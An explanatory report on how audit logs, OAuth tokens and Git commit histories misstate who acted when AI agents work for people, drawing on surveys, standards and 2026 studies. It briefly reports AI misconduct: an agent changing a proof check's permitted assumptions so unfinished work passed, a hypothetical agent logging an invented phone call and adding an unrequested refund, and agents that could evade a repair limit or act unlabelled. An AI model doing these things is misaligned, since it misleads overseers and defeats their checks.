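# How logs and records misstate who did what when AI is involved

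## What does a record leave out when an AI agent acts for someone?

Organisations keep records to establish who did what, and when. AI agents make this harder. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to take actions, such as sending an email, changing a file or making a payment. When an agent acts for a person, several people and programs usually contribute to the result, but the official record often shows only one name and one event. "System-of-record distortion" is a descriptive label for this simplification, not an established term. Researchers mostly write of an "attribution gap" or an "auditability gap".

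### Records and the trust placed in them

A system of record is the store that an organisation treats as the authoritative account of a matter, such as a case file, a code repository or an audit log. The Society of American Archivists' *system of record* entry reserves the term for the store that holds the "official, authenticated, or canonical information", even if copies exist elsewhere. The Washington State Office of Financial Management's *System of Record (SOR)* definition is stricter and allows only one such system for each piece of information. This rule keeps two stores from contradicting each other, but it also means that a simplified account in the official store prevails over a fuller one elsewhere.

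An audit log is "a chronological record of system activities", according to the *audit log* entry in the security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Organisations keep these logs so that someone can later check who did what. Each line usually has fields for the actor, the action, the object, the time and the result. In Microsoft's *auditLogRecord resource type*, a format for logs of its office software, the actor field is `userId`, defined as the user "who performed the action". Separate fields hold the name of the activity and the object it affected, such as the path of a file. US federal security controls require a little more. Under *Audit and Accountability (AU)* from FedRAMP, the programme that clears cloud services for government use, records must establish what type of event occurred, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the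 identity of anyone or anything associated with it.

Organisations have reasons to trust such entries, and American evidence law sets out some of them. Courts generally exclude hearsay, meaning statements made outside court and offered as proof of what they assert, but they make an exception for routine business records. The committee note to that exception, printed in the U.S. Code (2013), lists the usual justifications: systematic checking, the habits of precision that come with regularity, the business's own reliance on its records, and the record-keeper's duty to be accurate. These are reasons to think that an entry is correct, but they don't show that it has room for everything that happened. An automatic log is more regular than any clerk, but if its format has no field for a particular detail, every entry will omit that detail.

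### Alice's email

The following invented example extends a scenario in *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), where an agent's email goes out after an earlier version fails a policy check.

Alice works in customer service. At 10:31 she asks an agent to answer a complaint about a late delivery, and turns to other work. The agent reads the case file and hands the writing to a sub-agent, a second AI system that it starts for this one task. The sub-agent's draft promises a full refund and quotes, by mistake, from another customer's order. A policy check, which is a program that inspects outgoing mail, blocks the draft. The agent rewrites it, taking out the other customer's details and leaving the refund in. At 10:41 a supervisor approves the new version. At 10:42 an email tool sends it, and the company's audit log gains one line:

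`alice, email.send, 10:42, success`

Everything in that line is true, on a fair reading. An email went out at 10:42, the mail server accepted it, and the process began with a request from Alice, through her account. Her name is in the actor field because of the credentials the tool presented. But the line omits the agent, the sub-agent, the blocked draft, the rewriting and the supervisor. The log also has no object field to show which message went to which customer. "Success" refers only to the sending of the email, not to whether the customer should have had a refund.

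*The Audit Trail Mismatch*, a blog post on tianpan.co, divides an agent's action into three facts: the user's request, the agent's decision about how to meet it, and the operation the tool carried out. Alice's log line takes its actor from the request and its action from the tool's operation. It leaves out the agent's decision to issue a refund, which Alice never asked for.

The missing facts may survive in other logs. In the blog's example, the chat window, the agent software, the tool and the email provider each keep a log, but the logs share no identifier. So "lost" here means lost from the authoritative account. Someone reading only that account has no reason to look elsewhere, because nothing in the entry marks it as incomplete. The entry would have been identical if Alice had typed the email herself and pressed send at 10:42. Mishra and Sharad (2026) make the general point in *Observability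 for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* that the same audit log can fit several incompatible accounts of who delegated what.

### Principals and chains

The principal is the person or organisation on whose authority an agent acts, here Alice and the company she acts for. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, use the word more broadly, for any party whose authority or accountability matters when an agent calls a tool. They arrange these parties in five layers, all of which were involved in one short email to a customer: the human user, the organisation that deploys the agent, the main agent, its sub-agents, and the tools or services they call.

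A delegation chain is the sequence from the principal through each agent and tool to the final action. For the sent email, the chain runs from Alice to the agent to the email tool. The sub-agent is on a side branch because it wrote text but didn't send anything, and the supervisor's approval comes from outside the chain. Real chains are often irregular in this way, and Surapani and colleagues note that delegation can branch and merge.

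Chain of custody sounds similar but means the documented history of who created, held and changed a piece of evidence. NIST's *chain of custody* entry calls for documenting each person who handled the evidence, the date and time, and the purpose of each transfer. If the customer sues, the delegation chain explains how the email came to be sent, while the chain of custody covers what happened to the log line between 10:42 and its use in court. A flawless chain of custody for Alice's line would prove that nobody had tampered with it, but the line would still omit the agent.

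### Five kinds of distortion

The most obvious fault in Alice's line is that it merges several actors into one. This problem rarely arises in ordinary software, where a person's click on a button is what South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, calls "a clear, auditable grant of intent", and one name in the actor field is enough. An agent has to interpret a loose instruction and work out the steps itself, but other systems often cannot tell its actions from the user's. The merging can also hide the person instead of the agent. Surapani and colleagues define the attribution gap as calls that carry a valid credential but cannot be traced to a task that a human authorised.

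A 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and the company Strata suggests that complete tracing of agent actions to a human sponsor is unusual. Only 28% of organisations could do it across all their environments. Surapani and colleagues cite the survey and conclude that, if the figure is representative, accountability is absent in about three-quarters of deployments. This overstates the result, because an organisation that can trace agents in nine of its ten systems would fall into the other 72%.

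Replacing "alice" with "agent" would not fix the problem. In *SARC*, a proposal for building rules into agent software, Besanson (2026) points out that a summary such as "the agent decided X" doesn't show whether someone delegated the decision or the agent made it on its own.

Alice's line also leaves out steps. Under NIST's definition, an *audit trail* should allow someone to reconstruct the sequence of activities leading to an event, but this line records only the last one. Nian and colleagues find that current agent tools rarely represent retries, approvals and handoffs as identifiable phases. When a record lacks these phases, an auditor cannot tell a normal send from a retry that bypassed the policy check.

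This loss can make it impossible to tell from the record whether the company followed its own rules. Suppose a supervisor must approve any reply to a complaint. Nian and colleagues allow three results when an auditor tests such a rule against a record: comply, violate, or undecidable. They prove that the result is undecidable if the rule depends on a field that is missing from every entry that could settle the matter. In Alice's case, the company followed its rule but cannot show this from the log, and adding more entries in the same format would not help.

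A record can overstate a person's involvement. Anyone who reads "alice" beside "email.send" will assume that Alice wrote the email, or at least read it, but she did neither. The record also omits the supervisor, who did have a say. Adding a field for approvals would fix that omission, but the field could also mislead, because it would contain the same name whether the supervisor studied the email or approved it unread.

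Events can also be missing or false. Suppose instead that the logging service fails at 10:42 and the email goes out with no entry, or that the agent, closing the case, adds a note that it telephoned the customer first when it made no such call. A log can omit the blocked draft and still work as its designers intended, but a missing send or an invented phone call is an error by the log's own standards. The federal evidence rules in the U.S. Code let a party use the absence of an entry to prove that something did not happen, provided that the organisation regularly kept records of such things and nothing suggests that the source is untrustworthy. Yet Nian and colleagues observe that their measure of coverage cannot by itself distinguish a phase that never occurred from one that occurred without leaving a record. They suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each phase may be necessary.

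A record can also show AI involvement where there was none. The next day Alice answers a complaint by herself in the same window, and the software labels the message "drafted with AI" because the assistant was on. If someone counts these labels to estimate how much work AI does, false labels can make the count too high and missing ones can make it too low, and the two errors may not cancel out.

### Distortion without falsification

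Alice's log is incomplete, but nobody lied in it. The US federal rules in eCFR's *Electronic Records Management* distinguish reliability from authenticity, which people often confuse. Reliability requires "a full and accurate representation" of the activity, while authenticity requires protection against unauthorised addition, deletion, alteration and concealment. Deleting the entry or swapping in a colleague's name would make the record inauthentic. Alice's entry is authentic, and accurate as far as it goes, but it is not full. A record is distorted in this sense if it misleads about who did what, whether or not anyone meant it to. Deliberate falsification also requires a person who knows the truth and sets out to hide it.

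An organisation may log an agent's action under its user's name without intending to deceive anyone, and security standards neither require this nor clearly forbid it. The federal control on non-repudiation, which is meant to stop people from denying what they did, requires irrefutable evidence that "an individual (or process acting on behalf of an individual)" performed an action. An entry with Alice's name arguably satisfies that wording whether Alice or her agent sent the email. The rule on the content of records more broadly covers the identity of any individuals or entities associated with the event, which a careful organisation could take to include the agent.

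A more detailed record does not always solve the problem. Besanson describes "attribution dilution", in which every action in a long chain of agents is properly attributed, but the link to the original principal still becomes unclear after enough handovers. If Alice's agent had used twelve sub-agents, someone could read forty accurate log lines and still not know what she had asked for.

### Blame, correction and learning

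Records matter most obviously for assigning blame. *Auditable Agents* holds that no agent system can be accountable unless it leaves enough trustworthy evidence to determine what happened and who was responsible. *AUDITA* (2026), a paper on tracing the causes of failures among groups of agents, connects the issue to two older ideas. One is the "responsibility gap", in which learning systems make it hard to find anyone who can answer for a harm. The other is the problem of "many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that no one is clearly responsible for it. A log like Alice's adds another problem because it names one person. If the refund turns out to be a costly mistake, the log will attribute it to someone who never saw the promise.

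Correcting an agent's error depends on finding someone who can stop the agent. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by agents from OpenAI. A service under attack has the traffic and the source accounts, while the AI company has the logs that link a session to a customer. The attack traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI and ask it to intervene, and the agents were traced to OpenAI only when two separate investigations connected. The paper acknowledges that human attackers cause the same difficulty, but agents act at machine speed and can do harm that no operator intended.

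Gaps in the record also make it harder to learn from mistakes, though this harm is less noticeable. The most useful fact about Alice's morning is that a sub-agent put one customer's details into a letter to another, and a policy check caught it. If the company's log keeps only successful sends, its managers can't use the log to find out how often this happens. They also can't tell whether the check catches nearly all such drafts or only the obvious ones.

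## Why does a log name the user, or a shared account, when an agent did the work?

Alice's name is in the log line because the email tool presented a credential in her name. Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent can split the work among four parties: the user who requests the task, the actor that chooses the action, the software that holds the credentials, and the service that receives the request. A log with a single actor field can record only one of them, and the credential usually determines which.

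### From login to log line

Many services use OAuth, a standard that lets a program use someone's account without being given the password. If Alice's company uses it, her email goes out in five steps.

1. Alice logs in to the authorization server, the system that checks identities and issues credentials, and permits the support assistant to send email for her.
2. The server gives the assistant an access token, a signed piece of data that states, among other things, whose access it represents and when it expires.
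3. The assistant's email tool sends the message to the mail service with the token attached.
4. The mail service checks the token.
5. The mail service sends the message and writes a log line, copying the token's subject into the actor field.

A simplified token for this case might look like this:

```
issuer (iss):        login.company.example
subject (sub):       alice
client (client_id):  support-assistant
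audience (aud):      mail.company.example
scope:               email.send
expires (exp):       11:31
```

*RFC 9068* (Bertocci, 2021), an internet standard for a common type of token, defines this layout. Under that standard the subject should be the user whenever a user authorised the access, so "alice" is the correct value. In step 4 the mail service confirms that the expected server issued the token, that the signature is valid, that the token is meant for this service and that it has not expired. These checks show that the token is genuine, but they don't show whether a person or a program chose to send this message. Many tokens are "bearer" tokens. A program can present a bearer token "as is without any additional proof of eligibility" beyond its contents, according to *RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), a standard for exchanging one token for another.

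Information about the agent is lost in two steps. The token has a field for the assistant as an application, but none for the particular agent, its sub-agent or the task. The mail service then copies the token's subject into its log and leaves out the client, so the log doesn't name the application either. Both steps comply with the standard, and nothing has malfunctioned.

The line can also mislead readers about when Alice was working. An authorization server may issue a refresh token, which a program can trade for new access tokens when the old ones expire. Jones and colleagues describe using refresh tokens when the user is no longer present. If the agent works through a backlog overnight with renewed tokens, the log will show Alice sending email at 3 a.m.

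Suppose the company also has the agent tidy the complaints queue without any user authorising the access. Under Bertocci's standard, the subject should then identify the application, and the log will show `support-assistant`. The same software therefore appears under a person's name in some lines and under its own in others. Anyone who notices this could reasonably but wrongly conclude that Alice herself did the work in the lines marked "alice".

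### Impersonation and delegation

Engineers called this difference impersonation versus delegation before AI agents became common. Jones and colleagues consider a program, A, that calls a service on behalf of a user, B. Under impersonation, A receives B's rights within some defined context and is "indistinguishable from B in that context". Under delegation, A "still has its own identity separate from B", and everyone understands that A is representing B.

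Impersonation in this sense is authorised, and the standard allows limits on what the agent may do and for how long, including a restriction to a single use. These limits reduce the harm an agent can do, but they don't make the record more accurate. If a token lets the agent send exactly one email as Alice, the log entry for that email still names Alice.

A program that exchanges one token for another to impersonate a user normally identifies itself to the authorization server, so that server could log which program made the request. But the standard doesn't require any other service to be informed, and the mail service may have no record of the impersonation.

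Delegation needs a token with information about both the user and the agent, which the standard calls a composite token. The token can name the agent in an `act` claim, for example. Composite tokens are optional. The authorization server decides whether to issue them, and a program requesting a token doesn't have to supply a credential for the agent.

Alice's token falls somewhere between the two. It names her as the subject and the assistant as the client, so a mail service that recorded both could distinguish the assistant's emails from those she sends with her usual mail program. If the service ignores the client field, its log will look the same as it would under impersonation.

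South blames impersonation for the auditability gap and argues that agents should instead act under explicit delegation, with a credential that identifies both the human and the agent.

### Three set-ups and the entries they produce

The credential an agent uses largely determines what a later reader can learn from the log. The table shows how Alice's email might appear under three arrangements.

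| Credential the agent uses | Log entry | What the entry omits |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's own | `alice, email.send, 10:42, success` | The agent and its task |
| A shared service account | `svc-support, email.send, 10:42, success` | Alice, the particular agent and its task |
| The agent's own, with a reference to Alice | `support-agent for alice, session 7f3c, email.send, 10:42, success` | The sub-agent, the blocked draft and the supervisor |

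An agent can use Alice's own credentials in several ways, some cruder than an OAuth token. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes coding agents that run on a developer's machine and take their credentials from the developer's local settings. AWS finds that, without further controls, developers often give these agents their own administrator credentials. When an agent commits code under a developer's login, the record likewise names the developer. Auth0's *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation*, a post from a seller of identity software, describes a user who asks an agent to summarise the sales pipeline. The agent fetches the data from Salesforce with the user's stored tokens, and the audit trail can look like normal user access.

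Agents that operate a web browser are even harder to tell apart from their users, because they click and type in the same interface. This also lets them bypass the controls a service applies to programs. South judges it "nearly impossible" to distinguish their actions from the user's.

A service account is a login that belongs to a program, and many tasks and users often share it. The entry `svc-support` correctly shows that software sent the email. But if thirty employees' agents and a nightly script all use that account, the entry doesn't show which of them sent it or who asked for the work. The log no longer names Alice as the sender of an email she never read, but an investigator, who could have started by asking her what happened, now has no person to ask.

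Some products already give agents separate identities and link them to a person. GitHub's documentation page *Agentic audit log events* lists a field called `actor_is_agent`, a session identifier that links to the agent's run, and a `user` field for the person who initiated the event. In the Microsoft format, by contrast, `userId` means the user who performed the action. If a company merges the two logs into one "user" column, "alice" will mean in some rows that Alice initiated the event and in others that she performed the action.

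A service can also mark a call as coming from an AI system without identifying which one. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard in which a program called the MCP server offers tools to the agent and calls the underlying services. When AWS runs the MCP server, it adds markers to every later call to an AWS service, so that access rules can treat AI actions differently from human ones. A server that customers run themselves doesn't add these markers automatically. Its owner must program it to attach tags and trust that nobody has altered the code. An agent that runs commands directly on the developer's machine bypasses the MCP server. The same agent could therefore make both marked and unmarked calls, so a missing marker doesn't prove that a human acted.

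### What an application's name leaves open

If the mail service did log the client field, the entry would include `support-assistant`, and a reader would know that Alice had not used her normal mail program. But that name identifies only the application, and every employee's copy of the assistant may share it. A single agent configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous instances, according to *AI Identity*, a report on standards for identifying agents (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026).

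The name also doesn't distinguish tasks. If Alice has one agent answering the delivery complaint and another issuing a credit note, both may present the same subject and the same client. Tokens usually have unique numbers, but these don't reliably separate tasks, because an agent may use one token for several tasks or renew its token halfway through one. The application's name stays the same when the company switches to a different AI model or rewrites the agent's instructions, either of which could explain a sudden run of bad refunds. South recommends that an agent's identity include its model, version and capabilities.

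In some systems the identifier reveals even less. MCP has supported dynamic client registration, which lets a program register itself with a server and receive a client identifier immediately. South warns that open registration of this kind creates clients with no link to a real developer or organisation. A log containing such an identifier might show that two calls came from the same registration, but not who was responsible for it.

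Services don't always record the client identifier beside each action. In the logs that AWS describes for its own MCP server, the OAuth client identifier appears in the events for signing in and issuing tokens. Later calls include a reference to the sign-in session, which an investigator has to use to find the earlier event. The investigator can still identify the application if both sets of events have been kept and they know to join them. If a service logs neither the client nor a reference to the session, an investigator can't trace an action to the application from that service's logs alone.

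### Losing the agent between services

An agent's identity may be lost between the MCP server and the service that does the work. The agent identifies itself to the server, but the server must then identify itself to the mail service or customer database. South finds that MCP hasn't fully standardised this second step and that developers often build their own solutions.

An MCP server can take a shortcut and pass the token it received on to another service. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) says that service may then log a request that appears to come from a different source, under a different identity, than the MCP server that made it. It also says the MCP server may be unable to tell its own clients apart, because another system issued their tokens and the server may not be able to read them.

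Another approach is to swap credentials at a gateway, a checkpoint that requests pass through. The gateway replaces a detailed token that identifies the agent with a simple key that an older service accepts. South recommends this as a bridge to existing systems, and the gateway can log both the human and the agent. But the older service records only the key's owner, so if it is the company's system of record, the official record is less detailed than the gateway's log.

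Sometimes an agent has more than one principal, so the problem exists before anyone issues a token. Suppose Alice and four colleagues give instructions to one agent in a shared chat channel. OAuth's designers had individual users in mind, and South finds that no popular protocol supports agents shared this way. If the agent uses one person's credentials, the log will attribute the group's work to that person.

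### Why organisations reuse credentials

A developer who gives an agent an existing login can start work at once. Giving the agent its own identity means creating an account, deciding what it may do and maintaining its credentials. AWS reports that its customers wanted agents to work with their existing permissions, without a separate permissions model for AI, though they also wanted the option of applying different rules to AI actions.

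In *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, Baron's (2026) survey report for the Cloud Security Alliance, half of the respondents said that setting up and maintaining authentication for a typical agent took at least a day, including 27% who said it took four days or more. Another 17% said it took less than a day, and 32% didn't know. Baron suggests that shared accounts and inherited permissions become "pragmatic shortcuts" when the proper work takes several days. This is plausible, but these figures don't show why people use the shortcuts.

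An older service may recognise only human users and service accounts, so an agent must appear as one or the other, even if the company has carefully identified it elsewhere. Responsibility for changing this is often unclear too. Baron found that 28% of respondents named the security team as the main owner of agents' access, 21% named developers, 19% named IT and only 9% named the team that specialises in identity.

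There is also a good security reason to tie an agent to its user's permissions. If Alice may not read payroll files, an agent working for her shouldn't be able to read them either, but it might if it used a powerful service account. A system can limit the agent to Alice's rights without logging its actions as hers, because a delegation token can separately identify the user whose rights apply and the agent using them.

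### How common the problem is

The main figures come from two surveys by the Cloud Security Alliance. Aembit and Strata, which sell identity products, each paid for one survey and helped write its questions, and both stand to gain if the problem looks large. The respondents were IT and security professionals describing their own organisations, so the results are informed opinions about what logs can show rather than tests of the logs.

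Baron reports the results of Aembit's January 2026 online survey, which had 228 respondents. Respondents could give several answers when asked how an agent's identity appears when it acts. An application or workload identity, meaning one assigned to a running program, was the most common answer, at 52%. Another 43% cited shared service accounts, 36% a dedicated identity for the agent, and 31% a human user's identity. Baron concludes that most agents borrow an identity, but the figures count organisations that use each method and don't show what share of agents rely on it.

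Only 32% of respondents said they could distinguish agents' actions from people's "very clearly". The headline finding that 68% of organisations cannot clearly do so slightly overstates this result, because it counts everyone else, which may include people who can usually tell.

In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to the underlying context or initiator, though only 25% agreed strongly. Both this figure and the 68% can be true when agents use their users' credentials, because a log entry with Alice's name identifies the person who started the task but doesn't show that an agent carried it out.

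The 28% figure for organisations that can trace agents' actions in all their environments comes from Strata's survey. Cloud Security Alliance surveyed 285 people for it in September and October 2025, so the answers are more than a year old. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reports that another 46% could trace actions in some environments, 9% could not trace any, and 16% were unsure.

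The wording of the 28% result changed as it spread. In the Alliance's article, the 28% can reliably trace actions "to a human or system", but Strata's wording is "a human sponsor". An organisation that could trace Alice's email only to `svc-support` might have counted itself among the 28%, so the proportion that can always trace actions to a person may be lower.

Other surveys suggest that shared credentials are common, though estimates vary. Strata reports that 44% of respondents used fixed keys for their agents, 43% used usernames and passwords, and 35% used shared service accounts. Otsuka and colleagues cite another industry survey in which 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared keys and only 21.9% treated agents as independent identities. That 21.9% is well below the 36% in Baron's report who gave agents a dedicated identity, perhaps because the questions differed.

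Baron also asked who is responsible when an agent does something unintended. The most common answer was security or IT teams (28%), followed by developers (25%) and business or product owners (18%). Only 6% named the user who started the task, but that user's name appears in the log when the agent uses their credentials.

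## How well do code histories show which changes an AI wrote?

Software projects keep unusually detailed records. Most use Git, a program that stores every saved version of a project, and many companies use their Git repository as the system of record for their code. Each saved set of changes, called a "commit", shows exactly which lines changed, which is far more than Alice's log line shows about her email. But Git's record of who made the change is much less reliable.

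### What Git records about authorship

Suppose Ben, a developer at Alice's company, asks a coding agent to stop the support assistant from quoting other customers' orders. The agent edits two files and commits the result on Ben's laptop. Git might show this:

```
Author:      Ben <ben@company.example>
AuthorDate:  Tue Oct 6 14:02 2026
Commit:      Ben <ben@company.example>
CommitDate:  Tue Oct 6 14:02 2026

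    Limit order lookups to the current customer

    Co-authored-by: Claude <noreply@anthropic.com>
```

The author is whoever wrote the change, and the committer is whoever added it to the repository. These can be different people, for example when a maintainer applies a patch that a contributor emailed. The rest is the commit message, which ends with a trailer, a labelled line that people and programs can search for. Git doesn't require trailers and treats them as ordinary text.

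Git takes the author's name and email address from settings on the computer without checking them. If Ben entered Alice's name and address, Git would record her as the author. He could also choose the dates. A hosting service such as GitHub checks that the account uploading the commits may write to the repository, but the commits can name someone else as the author. Developers can add a cryptographic signature to show that the holder of a particular key made the commit, but signing is optional, and an agent on Ben's laptop may be able to use Ben's key. An author name in Git is therefore weaker evidence than Alice's name in her company's log, which came from a credential that a server had checked.

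*Is This Code Mine?* (Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro, 2026) describes a university course in which commit dates proved easy to forge. Eighteen pairs of students had to build applications with AI agents and commit a dated specification for each part before its code. One team had written no specifications, so a student asked the agent for some dated from the repository's first day, and the team replaced its history. The new history had 75 commits. Of these, 22 added specifications, including three dated before the repository existed. The researchers recovered the original 39 commits with help from GitHub's activity log, which the team could not rewrite.

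### A project with known authorship

Researchers can rarely check whether Git's author fields are correct. One exception is a mathematics project described in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026), in which language models wrote all the code and made all the commits. The team took a theorem used to prove MIP\* = RE, a result in quantum complexity theory, and translated it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The finished library had 126,367 lines. People set the goals, resolved differences between the Lean version and the published paper, and audited the result.

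The team then compared this with the repository's history up to 24 June 2026. In an accurate history, every commit would have named an agent, but only 788 of the 2,778 (28.4%) did.

| How Git records the commit | Commits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Under an agent's own account | 464 | 16.7% |
| Under a human's account, with an agent as co-author | 324 | 11.7% |
| Under a human's account, with no agent named | 1,990 | 71.6% |

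Human accounts therefore appear as the author of 2,314 commits, or 83.3%. Someone who looked only at the author field would conclude that people had done most of the work, and reading the trailers as well would still leave more than two-thirds of the agents' commits unidentified.

Lu and colleagues trace the problem to inherited settings. Early in the project, agents ran in terminals on the developers' own computers, used each computer's default Git credentials, and added no trailers. The team only later gave the agents their own identities and set up co-author trailers, and these changes did not correct the earlier commits.

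The claim that agents wrote everything comes from the team itself, but the team ran the sessions and is better placed to know than anyone reading the repository. The 28.4% figure depends on how early this team set up its labels, so it isn't an estimate for other projects. But it shows that a history can be wrong about most of its commits even when nobody is trying to hide anything.

The same thing happened in the project's discussions. Developers usually propose changes through a pull request, a page where others can comment before the changes join the main code. Review agents with their own bot accounts started all 6,426 comment threads attached to particular lines of code. Other agents used the developers' credentials to write 782 of the 790 replies, so those replies appear under the developers' accounts and look like people answering the review agents' criticisms.

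Missing labels can also weaken safeguards. The project stopped its automatic repairs after five consecutive commits with a repair marker in their subject lines, and any unmarked commit reset the count. If an agent had left out the marker, it could have kept making repairs past the limit.

Git recorded what changed much more reliably than who changed it. On 20 May an agent altered a list of permitted assumptions so that an unfinished proof would pass an automatic check. An audit found the edit fourteen minutes later, and the commit shows exactly what the agent changed, whatever name it lists as the author.

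### Why agents' labels go missing

Coding agents identify themselves in different ways. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the traces that agents leave on GitHub. An agent most often appears as co-author, with the developer as author. Less often, the agent is listed as the author, and some agents add a line such as "Generated by". Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can add a co-author line to a commit. In October 2025, a search for the email address in that line returned about 2.7 million commits, while a search for commits with Claude as author returned about 38,000.

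Other agents leave traces outside the commit, such as in branch names. The same searches found only 305 commits with the address of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but about 2.1 million matches for the prefix Codex gives its branches (separate lines of work that developers later merge). Someone who counted only commit trailers would have concluded that hardly anyone used Codex.

Users can also switch the labels off. Claude Code signs its commits by default, but users can turn this off in its settings, and Robbes and colleagues saw instruction files telling agents never to sign. More than 40% of the projects with some trace of an agent had none in their commits. Some of those projects may have set up an agent and never used it, so this figure doesn't show how many hid an agent's work.

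A label can also cover too much or too little. It applies to a whole commit, even if a developer rewrote half of the agent's code before committing it. Many teams also use "squash" merges, which combine all the commits on a branch into one. If an agent made five of those commits and a developer made two, the combined commit has one author, and any label that survives the merge doesn't show who wrote which lines.

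Asking developers afterwards may not establish which code an AI wrote. Students in the Brazilian researchers' study had to state in every commit which agent produced it, or that they had written or edited the code by hand. Pinto and colleagues compared these labels with students' survey estimates of their own share of the code. For the 15 students with enough labelled commits, the two measures were essentially uncorrelated (0.02). Eleven of them had never declared any handwritten code, yet they credited themselves with a median of 20%. The sample is small, and some students may have counted their ideas as code. One claimed 55% because "the ideas, structure, and modeling" came before the agent's work.

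### Detecting agents without their labels

When labels are missing, the commits themselves might still reveal who wrote them, which matters to the people involved as well as to researchers. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer rejected it as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment. The contributor said that AI had only autocompleted code. The commits had no agent label, and the available evidence could not show who was right.

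The October 2026 study tested whether software could do better. The researchers collected 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 established GitHub repositories, covering periods before and after coding agents became available. They used author accounts or trailers to identify commits by five agents (Claude Code, Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Google Jules). They left out Codex because their rules could not identify its commits. They treated commits as human if they had no recognised sign of AI or an ordinary bot.

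They then removed the identifying labels and trained several detectors to separate the two groups. The detectors used either features such as message length, change size and code style, or the words of the message and the code directly. They tested the detectors on repositories not used in training.

The best detector on the full test set ranked an agent's commit above a human's in about 86% of random pairs. But agents had made only 5.9% of the commits in the test, and only about a third of the commits the detector flagged came from a labelled agent (precision 0.332). In a typical batch of 10,000 commits, about 590 would be by agents. The detector would find roughly 290 of these and also flag roughly 590 commits labelled human, so a maintainer who rejected every flagged commit would reject about twice as many apparently human contributions as agent ones.

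Some of those apparent mistakes may be correct identifications. The researchers count unlabelled commits as human, and by that rule 1,990 of the agents' commits in the Lean project would count as human. A detector that recognised them as the agents' work would get a worse score. Horikawa and colleagues acknowledge that undisclosed AI use could bias their results, in a direction they cannot determine. They also point out that finding a commit whose label they have removed is a different task from finding one whose author never disclosed using an agent.

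The detectors relied mostly on how much the agents wrote about their changes. In a typical repository, the median Claude Code commit message had 73 words, while the median human one had 10. When the researchers compared commits of similar size from the same repository, month and programming language, the best detector's success rate on Claude Code fell from 86% of pairs to 60%. Guessing would give 50%. When the detector used only the code changes, its success rate fell to 53%. An agent instructed to write short messages would probably be much harder to detect.

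Such a signal is also unstable. When the researchers trained the word-based detector without any Claude Code commits, it ranked Claude Code's commits above human ones only 52% of the time. Another detector, trained on June 2025 data and never updated, scored 83% on Copilot in July 2025, 61% in May 2026 and 78% in August 2026. The drop came as fewer Copilot commits contained the tool's standard message template. People's messages have also been getting longer, which narrows the gap between them and AI-written ones. With 16 examples and no special training, a recent OpenAI model, gpt-6-sol, did about as well as the purpose-built detectors on a smaller sample.

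Horikawa and colleagues conclude that detectors can help maintainers choose which commits to look at first but can't replace a record made at the time. They advise researchers to treat the number of commits labelled as an agent's as a minimum, since agents can work without leaving a label. This advice is sound if the labels are true, but in spring 2026 a popular code editor began adding some false ones.

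### Credit for work Copilot did not do

Visual Studio Code (VS Code) is Microsoft's code editor, and Copilot is its built-in AI assistant. VS Code's *February 2026 (version 1.110)* (2026) release notes, published on 4 March, announced a setting that can add a "Co-authored-by" trailer to commits containing AI-generated code. It had three values. The default, "off", added nothing. "chatAndAgent" added the trailer for code from Copilot's chat or agent mode, and "all" also covered the inline suggestions that appear as a developer types.

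The default then changed from "off" to "all" on 16 April, according to Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs*. heise online's *WTF* reports that the default was "chatAndAgent" in a brief test of version 1.118. The two accounts can both be correct, since Horikawa and colleagues note that the default changed in three consecutive releases. TechRadar's *'That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow'* places the fault in March, but the March release only introduced the setting and left it off.

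Developers complained that Microsoft had turned the feature on without telling them, so the trailer appeared in commits where they had used Copilot but had not chosen to credit it. Their more serious complaint was that the trailer also appeared in commits they had made without Copilot, even when they had disabled the editor's AI features.

Dmitriy Vasyura, the reviewer who had approved the change, apologised for turning the feature on without enough scrutiny and agreed that "it should not be reporting changes that were not done by AI". He denied any "ill intent" and said that some customers expected the feature and that many similar tools did the same. It's FOSS reported on 5 May that a fix had restored "off" as the default and corrected the faulty detection. The fix reached users in version 1.119.

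A false label could harm individual developers. One user quoted by Windows Central worried about appearing to use an AI tool that their company had not approved. Removing a label is also awkward, because Git calculates each commit's identifier from its contents, including the message. Correcting the message therefore produces a new commit with a new identifier, and every later commit built on it must change too. In *Revert commit message due to a bug in VS code*, an issue on the code site of the mobile-phone standards body 3GPP, a contributor asks the project to replace the message of one affected commit. Many projects may leave these labels in place.

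A researcher who counted every commit from that period with a Copilot trailer would include some that Copilot had nothing to do with. Horikawa and colleagues avoided this in their Copilot count by requiring the Copilot account to be the author.

Even without the fault, the trailer would have been a crude measure. Under "all", a developer who accepted one inline suggestion received the same trailer as one who had Copilot write the whole file. VS Code adds the trailer only to commits made inside the editor, so if Ben used Copilot there and then committed from the command line, his commit would not mention Copilot.

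### Whom should the history name?

Some of the confusion arises because people disagree about who counts as a change's author. GitHub's cloud agent, a version of Copilot that runs on GitHub's servers, lists itself as the author on its commits and the person who assigned the task as a co-author. Claude Code usually lists the person as the author and itself as a co-author. Release notes sometimes credit the person "with" Copilot instead.

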